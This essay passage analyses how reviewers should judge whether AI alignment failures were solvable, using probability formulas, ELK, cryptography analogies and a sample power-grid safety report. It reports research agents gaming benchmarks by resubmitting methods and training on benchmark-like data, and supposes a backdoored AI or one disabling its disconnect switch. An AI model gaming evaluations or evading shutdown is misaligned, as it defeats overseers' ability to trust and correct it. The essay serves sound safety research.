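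An exact definition doesn't guarantee a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* notes that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. The digits of π appear to be evenly distributed, but mathematicians consider a proof of this out of reach. An alignment case could likewise be unsolvable without anyone being able to prove it.

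### What finding neither tells a reviewer

A calculation can show how much a reviewer learns when people have found neither a working method nor an impossibility proof. The probabilities here are invented. Suppose a case has a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is solvable, there was a 40% chance that someone would have found a working method by now. If it isn't, there was a 30% chance that someone would have found a proof.

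Imagine 1,000 such cases:

- Of the 500 solvable cases, people find a method for 200, which leaves 300.
- Of the 500 unsolvable cases, people find a proof for 150, which leaves 350.
- There are 650 unresolved cases, and 300 of them are solvable, or about 46%.

The reviewer started at 50% and ends at 46%, so years of unsuccessful research have barely changed the estimate. The general formula is

P(solvable | neither found) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

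where *p* is the initial chance that the case is solvable, *m* is the chance that people would have found a method if it is, and *q* is the chance that they would have found a proof if it isn't. Changing these inputs gives:

| Initially solvable (p) | Method found if solvable (m) | Proof found if unsolvable (q) | Solvable, given neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 12.5% |
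| 50% | 40% | 90% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 40% | 30% | 18% |

The estimate changes a lot only when one of the two searches was much more likely to succeed than the other. If people would almost certainly have found a method if one existed, not finding one is strong evidence that the case is unsolvable, and if they would almost certainly have found an impossibility proof if one existed, not finding one is strong evidence that the case is solvable. When both chances are 90%, finding neither leaves a 50% estimate unchanged. But this outcome had only a 10% chance, so the reviewer should suspect that at least one of the searches was less thorough than it seemed.

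For ELK, the estimate depends heavily on how a reviewer counts the 197 contest proposals. Suppose that, if ELK is solvable, each proposal independently had a 1% chance of working. Then there was an 86% chance that at least one would work, and with *q* at 30%, the chance that ELK is solvable falls to about 16%. But the proposals weren't independent. If they amounted to only ten different ideas, the chance that one would work was about 10%, and the estimate rises to 56%, because the lack of a proof is now stronger evidence than the lack of a method.

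A reviewer should also count research effort instead of years. ARC moved on to explanations in late 2022, so researchers have done less direct work on reporters since then than one would expect from the time elapsed.

Christiano made an informal argument of this kind in 2021. He expected that if alignment was impossible in the worst case, researchers could probably say something about why. He didn't yet see a good reason to think it impossible, so he became a little more optimistic. With *m* at 10% and *q* at 60%, the formula also raises the estimate, from 50% to 69%. However, the argument depends on a high *q*. Saying something about why a problem is hard is much easier than proving it impossible, so a reviewer waiting for a proof should use a lower value.

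If nobody is looking for a proof, *q* is zero and the lack of one is no evidence. This is one reason to follow the advice, quoted by a reader in response to Christiano's essay, of Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing. Lynch and her colleagues often worked on an impossibility proof until they got stuck, then on an algorithm until they got stuck, and so on. She warned against working only on the proof, because the task may be possible.

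A failed attempt to prove impossibility may reveal a method that the proof doesn't cover. A failed method may also suggest what such a proof needs to show.

### Automated researchers

AI systems that do research could make both searches faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with each one, and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

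The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They also outscored ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

Chen and colleagues had these agents work on failures that existing benchmarks can measure, not on ELK, which they name as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. A benchmark for deception contains questions whose answers the researchers know. An honest reporter and a human simulator could both do well on it, so a high score wouldn't show which of them the agents had produced.

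The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored. Some resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others trained on data designed to resemble the benchmark. Similar cheating would be harder to notice in a proposed solution to ELK, because nobody has a reliable way to score such solutions.

Christiano reports that ARC's researchers rely heavily on AI in their work, and that ARC is hiring someone to automate more of it. But he warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop" that merely looks good in the short term.

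If automation helps more with proofs than with methods, an unresolved case should look more solvable. Suppose automated provers raise *q* from 30% to 80% while *m* stays at 40%. If we then found neither a method nor a proof, the chance that the case is solvable would be 75%. This reasoning applies only if someone has stated the problem precisely enough for a prover to work on, which nobody has done for ELK as a whole.

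### A third verdict

When a method fails and neither side can show whether another would have succeeded, the reviewer should record the case as *open*, which neither excuses the method nor counts as a proven fault. The reviewer can add an estimate, such as 46%, but shouldn't use a cutoff to convert it into an excuse or a fault. In the contest example, the estimate ranged from 16% to 56% depending on how someone counted similar proposals.

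Open cases don't affect the ranking of known methods, because every known method fails in them. If a rival method within the comparison class succeeds, the case is solvable and no longer open.

Open cases affect whether a method meets the relative standard. Suppose a method succeeds in every case known to be solvable but fails in three open cases. It meets the standard only if all three are unsolvable. If each has a 46% chance of being solvable and they are independent, the chance that the method meets the standard is about 16%. If the three share one obstacle, so that all are solvable or none are, the chance is 54%. The developer can say that nobody has shown the method to violate the standard, but not that the method meets it.

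A developer may be happy to leave a case open forever, since an open case burdens them little more than an excused one. The reviewer should therefore record the date, the comparison class, the methods people have tried, why each one failed, and whether anyone has seriously looked for an impossibility proof. A later reviewer can then see whether there is new evidence.

Four kinds of evidence can close a case:

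- **A working method.** Someone names a method in the comparison class and shows that it succeeds in this case. It doesn't have to work anywhere else. For ELK, it could be a training objective that finds the direct translator even when simulating a person is simpler and faster. The original failure then counts as a fault.
- **A proof.** Someone shows that every method in the comparison class fails, perhaps by relying on a well-supported assumption about what is hard to compute. The reviewer then excuses the failure. Friedl's theorem doesn't go this far, because it covers only indifferent strategies.
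- **A contradiction.** Someone shows that the situation couldn't arise, and nobody can repair the description while keeping the failure. The reviewer removes the case from the list.
- **A missing detail.** Someone shows that the answer depends on something the description left out, such as the size of the predictor. The reviewer divides the case in two and judges each part separately.

Another failed proposal isn't enough to close a case, especially if the proposal resembles earlier ones, and neither is a better score on questions that people can already answer.

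A working method discovered in 2028 may show that a method from 2022 failed in a solvable case. The reviewer should then change the verdict on the older method from "open" to "fault", as long as the new method fits the original budget and uses only information that was available in 2022. The developers may have had no realistic way to discover the better method in time, so the new verdict doesn't mean they were careless.

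## Accounting for the cases the standard excuses

A method loses no marks for failing in an excused case, but if that case turns out to be the real one, people still have to live with the result. The chance that a method succeeds has two factors:

P(success) = P(solvable) × P(success | solvable)

The chosen method's overall chance of success is the product of two factors. The first is the chance that the real case is solvable, meaning that some method in the comparison class could succeed in it. The second is the chance that the chosen method succeeds if the case is solvable. Unsolvable cases add nothing to the total.

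The relative standard grades only the second factor. Suppose one method works in 95% of solvable cases and a rival works in 80%, with cases weighted by their probability:

| Chance that the case is solvable | First method succeeds | Rival succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| 50% | 47.5% | 40% | 7.5 points |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8% | 1.5 points |

The first method is better in every row, so the relative score ranks the two correctly. But the first method's relative score is 95% in every row, including the last, where the method fails more than nine times out of ten. Publishing only the relative score therefore hides how often no method could succeed.

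Relative scores rank two methods reliably only if both use the same comparison class and the same cases. If one company's method succeeds in 95% of solvable cases, and half of its cases are solvable, it succeeds in 47.5% of all cases. Another company, with a narrower AI, might report success in only 70% of solvable cases. If 90% of its cases are solvable, its method succeeds in 63% of all cases.

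An absolute bar can be very loose and still rule out a method with an excellent relative score. In *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If half the cases are solvable, the 95% method would fail 52.5% of the time, so it would miss this bar if failure meant a catastrophe of that size. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who got the risk well below certain disaster could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort. That is possible only if the chance of an unsolvable case is also below 5%, because work on the method improves only its success rate on solvable cases.

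### What Christiano's estimates cover

In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed in 2021 that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story. Elsewhere, he put the probability that the task is possible at 50%. He wrote that it would be crazy to be confident based on the intuitions behind that number, and that feasibility was one of his biggest concerns about his approach.

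Taken literally, the two figures imply that if such a strategy exists, researchers have a 50–100% chance of finding it. Christiano may not have meant the figures to be combined this way, since he seems to use 50% loosely for both.

Neither figure is an estimate of the first factor. Christiano was asking whether one strategy could handle every plausible case, and the real case may be much easier than the worst one. In a reply to a commenter, he said most of his optimism came from elsewhere. He thought "winging it" might well work for long enough that early AI systems would change the whole situation. His hopes for new alignment theory lowered his estimate of the total risk by perhaps 25–50%. A total risk of 20%, for example, would fall to between 10% and 15%.

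His later estimates were for different questions, about ELK and ARC's own prospects, so the 2021 range shows only what he thought then.

Christiano also thought that a failed search would probably turn up "hard cases", simple situations where egregious misalignment feels inevitable. This is a good answer to the worry that worst-case research conceals impossibility, because the researchers would be looking for impossible cases and publishing them. However, a feeling of inevitability is weak evidence that a case is impossible. A hard case is usually one where every known method fails, so a judge should record it as open. The search will also miss any case that nobody thinks of.

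### Whether solvability depends on the facts

In the comments on the essay, Christiano said that egregious misalignment seems preventable and that this intuition doesn't depend on empirical facts, so he found it plausible that the solvability of alignment doesn't depend on them either. The commenter asked whether he meant that there is no possible world in which people like us build a very capable AI that becomes egregiously misaligned, and had no way to build it without this happening.

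Christiano had compared misalignment to a computer that starts recording its owner's keystrokes after opening a malicious compressed file. He thought a programmer should be able to write software that doesn't do this, whatever the facts about compression. But when he imagined someone asking for a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, his reaction was "why would that be possible?" The commenter suggested that the cases differ because some load is heavy enough to bring down any bridge, while an AI can probably be handled safely in *some* way other than not building it.

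The software comparison is persuasive because programmers already know how to write a program that opens a compressed file without recording keystrokes. Nobody has a comparable design for a highly capable AI. Another commenter similarly argued that it is easy to bet a new bridge will stand only because engineers already know how to design one that does.

Even if Christiano is right about the overall problem, whether a particular case is solvable can also depend on empirical facts. A complexity penalty might find an honest reporter for a small predictor but not for a large one. Whether any practical method works for the large one depends partly on the resources each method needs.

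If solvability is a mathematical fact, a 50% chance of it may apply to all developers together rather than to each independently. Suppose ten developers each build an AI. If each AI has an independent 50% chance of being a solvable case, the chance that all ten are unsolvable is 1 in 1,024. If one unknown theorem decides all ten cases, that chance is 50%, and adding more developers doesn't reduce it.

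The same kind of risk could affect plans to have AI do alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says these plans require people to be able to evaluate the research, prevent AIs from sabotaging it, and supply enough time, data and computation. He thinks any of these could plausibly fail, but that people can do a lot to improve the odds. A commenter on the piece describes a limit to such improvements. Developers can judge progress in AI capabilities by revenue or chip production, but alignment depends on human judgment, which may be faulty. The commenter argues that if capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, this is an "irreducible logical risk" that no amount of hard work can lower. The commenter doesn't show that it is easier, so the argument justifies adding a shared risk to the estimate but doesn't justify assuming the worst.

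### Doubts from cryptography

Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's essay, said the analogy with cryptography had made him a lot more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography.

A 2024 comment on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* raises the worry that a proof of an AI design's safety could later turn out to contain an error or to formalize the wrong notion of safety. The commenter, who had worked on provable security, said both mistakes still happen in cryptography after decades of practice.

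In the same discussion, someone offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that a project to build a provably unpickable lock would not succeed by the end of 2026. Before settling the terms, the participants discussed what "pick" means. A robot arm that takes the master key from the owner's pocket opens the lock without picking it, so a flawless proof about the lock's mechanism could still fail to keep a burglar out.

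Christiano suggested SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers securely, as a test of Dai's analogy. In 2002, cryptographers published a proof that SSH's encryption was secure. In 2009, other cryptographers showed how to recover small pieces of encrypted messages by exploiting the packet length field, which was not in the proof's model.

This history gives each side some support. Dai can point out that the attack worked despite the proof. Christiano expected that a theorist could usually describe attacks that a security proof doesn't rule out, and that practical systems remain vulnerable mostly because people don't give security enough priority. Anyone who compared the model with the real system could have noticed the length field. Christiano conceded that studying concrete cases of subtle errors might make him more pessimistic. He also doubted the analogy, because he thought alignment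 is more about avoiding creating an adversary than about resisting an existing one.

Cryptographers have since brought their proofs closer to practice. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, says that people used to associate provable security with inefficient designs, but that practice-oriented work has made this view outdated. The same could happen in alignment, but cryptographers had many years to learn from broken systems, while developers of a highly capable AI may not survive the first serious mistake.

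These doubts mostly concern the second factor, because a flawed proof makes people overestimate how often their method works but doesn't make a case unsolvable. Suppose a developer believes that a method works in 95% of solvable cases, but the proof behind this figure has a 20% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the method works in only half of them. The corrected figure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. If half of all cases are solvable, the overall chance of success falls from 47.5% to 43%.

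Dai has also questioned how much anyone can infer from the absence of known failures. He worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's only because it had received less scrutiny, and estimated that people had discussed it online at least ten times less. This is a strong objection to any estimate that rests on nobody having found a failure story.

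More recently, Dai wrote that reality is near the most pessimistic end of what he had expected, because the transition to advanced AI will probably happen while many philosophical problems are still open. He considers this an additional reason to pause AI development. His concern affects whether people will find a method in time, which they could fail to do even if every case is solvable.

### What "solvable in principle" means

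Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI development, argues that researchers have assumed, but not shown, that advanced AI can be controlled. He compares them to inventors who kept testing new perpetual-motion machines, and wants funders to spend a few million dollars investigating whether the problem is unsolvable.

Ellen is right that nobody has shown that highly capable AI can be aligned, and his request for research is reasonable. But his comparison to perpetual motion assumes too much. A physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine without examining it because conservation of energy applies to every machine. No equally well-established law rules out every way of aligning an AI.

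Ellen argues that a self-sustaining AI would affect the world in more ways than any control system could track, and that over a long enough time these effects would kill everyone. Whether this makes a case unsolvable depends partly on how long success has to last. An AI with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. An author who sets no time limit may classify many cases as unsolvable without noticing that the missing limit is the reason.

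*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a $10 million prize for a proof that alignment is impossible. The title refers to a Manhattan Project calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. If physicists had found that it would, governments could have secured the world's uranium and watched for enrichment plants. The proposer later agreed that a proof that alignment is possible should also win.

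The replies use "possible" in different senses. One commenter said that a mind that wants what you want already exists, namely your own. Another suggested simulating the most intelligent and moral people at 10,000 times normal speed. The proposer answered that such a simulation might be trustworthy at that speed but not at 20,000 or 30,000 times normal speed, because greater power brings new temptations. There was also the question of whether developers could identify an aligned AI if they had one.

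A person who calls alignment "solvable in principle" could mean that an aligned AI could exist, that developers could build one, that they could recognize it, or that it would stay aligned as it became more capable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an aligned AI could exist. If it could, there is a 60% chance that an affordable method could produce it, and if so, a 50% chance that developers could tell it apart from a treacherous one. The chance that all three hold is about 30%. Two people who agree on these estimates could still give 99% and 30% as the chance that alignment is solvable, because they mean different things by "solvable".

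The relative standard requires a method to succeed only where some method in the comparison class could. The existence of a good human mind doesn't show that such a method exists, because a developer can't install that mind in place of the AI it has trained.

One commenter thought it largely irrelevant whether alignment is possible, because nobody should start a reaction that nobody knows how to contain. That is correct for deciding whether to deploy a system today, since a method that fails does the same damage whether or not a better one could exist. Solvability matters more for deciding what to do next. If a case is solvable, further research on methods might help; otherwise, the developer has to change the budget, the system or the plan to build it.

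### How excuses multiply

Excusing a failure raises the relative score without changing the method. Suppose a method succeeds in 12 of 20 equally likely cases:

| Failures excused | Relative score | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 20, or 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 12 of 17, or 71% | 60% |
| 5 | 12 of 15, or 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 12 of 12, or 100% | 60% |

A developer can reach the last row without lying outright. After the first failure, it notices that the only successful rival needed 12% more computation than the benchmark, and sets the limit on extra computation at 10%. After the second, it decides that a method using outside experts shouldn't count. After the third, it cites a theorem that covers most of the remaining methods. Each decision may sound reasonable, but the developer made it after learning which failure it needed to excuse.

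The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a given failure is excusable under one in five reasonable definitions of the comparison class. A developer that tries ten such definitions, and can choose whichever it likes, has an 89% chance of finding at least one that excuses the failure, if the definitions are independent. (The chance that none of them does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.)

Fixing the comparison class in advance prevents this only if the developer also fixes the list of cases and what counts as success, and publishes all three with a date. If the developer later finds a good reason to change the class, it can report the scores under both versions.

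Anyone who excuses a method's failure in a case must show that no method in the class could have succeeded there. The same excuse then covers every other method in the class. If a company excuses its own method's failure in a case but criticizes a rival's method for failing in the same case, either the excuse or the criticism is wrong.

Developers should also publish every excused case, with its grade of evidence, its probability and what would happen if it occurred. They should regularly review excuses that depend on a computation being hard. According to an assessment that Willison (2026) posted in July, AI is becoming good at attacking cryptographic systems just as engineers adopt new ones that rely on less familiar mathematical problems. In the best case, these attacks fail and people become more confident that the new problems are hard. If an attack succeeds, developers must withdraw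 any excuse that relies on the difficulty of that problem.

### A sample report

The following report concerns an imaginary company that wants an AI to run a regional power grid. All the numbers are invented.

The company fixed its terms on March 1, before testing anything. The comparison class contains every method that adds at most 10% to the cost of the unaligned benchmark and needs at most 50 experts for six months. The methods may examine the model's internals. Success means the AI keeps the grid running and accepts correction for ten years.

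| Cases | Probability | Result | Verdict and evidence | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reasons in ways that people can check | 85% | Succeeds | Solvable | – |
| The AI learns mistakes from its training labels | 3% | Fails | Fault: a rival method succeeds | Blackouts lasting hours |
| A hidden trigger that no affordable method can find or disable | 2% | Fails | Excused: grade 3, assuming that nobody can unscramble the code in time | Permanent loss of control |
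| The AI uses concepts that people can't interpret | 6% | Fails | Open: every known method fails | Permanent loss of control |
| Cases nobody has described | 4% | Unknown | None | Unknown |

The method's relative score is 85/88, or about 97%, counting only the cases known to be solvable. If all the open cases prove solvable, the score drops to 85/94, or about 90%. If someone unscrambles the code and finds a practical way to disable the trigger, the excused cases become faults, and the score is 85/90, or about 94%.

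None of these changes affects the safety of the company's method. Its overall chance of success is between 85% and 89%, depending on the cases nobody has described, and the chance of permanently losing control is between 8% and 12%. The company should report these figures next to the relative score.

The probability column is the weak point of such a report because its numbers are partly guesswork. The company should say who made each estimate and give a range. Rough numbers can still be enough for a decision. Suppose the company will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently losing control. The excused cases alone carry 20 times that risk, so no method in the class could meet the limit. This would be true even if the company had overestimated their probability tenfold.

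### Safety cases count every failure

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptably low for a particular use in a particular setting. It has to cover the excused cases because it concerns the harm a system might do, whether or not its developer could have done better.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts commercial aviation's record at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. That figure includes crashes that no pilot could have prevented. A pilot may deserve no blame for such a crash, but an airline that left it out of its statistics would mislead its passengers. The same essay notes that the death rate per kilometer took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, and that AI developers don't have that long. They must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they have a comparable record of disasters, so they have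 to rely more on analyzing cases that haven't happened.

Even if no alignment method works in an excused case, a developer can make a safety case by showing that the excused case is very unlikely or that its consequences would be limited. The developer can also change the system's surroundings. One participant in the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* describes safety as a property of a whole system, including its social and technical context. A power company, for example, could restrict which equipment the AI controls, keep trained operators on duty and install a switch that disconnects the AI.

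Suppose these measures prevent a permanent loss of control in 99% of the cases where the AI would otherwise cause one. In the sample report, the risk from the excused and open cases falls from 8% to 0.08%, below the company's limit of 0.1%. If the cases nobody has described would also all lead to a loss of control without the measures, the total risk falls from 12% to 0.12%, which is still above the limit.

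The company would also need evidence for the 99% figure. A test with a cooperative AI wouldn't provide it, because the switch has to work when alignment has already failed, and an AI trying to keep control of the grid may have disabled the switch first.
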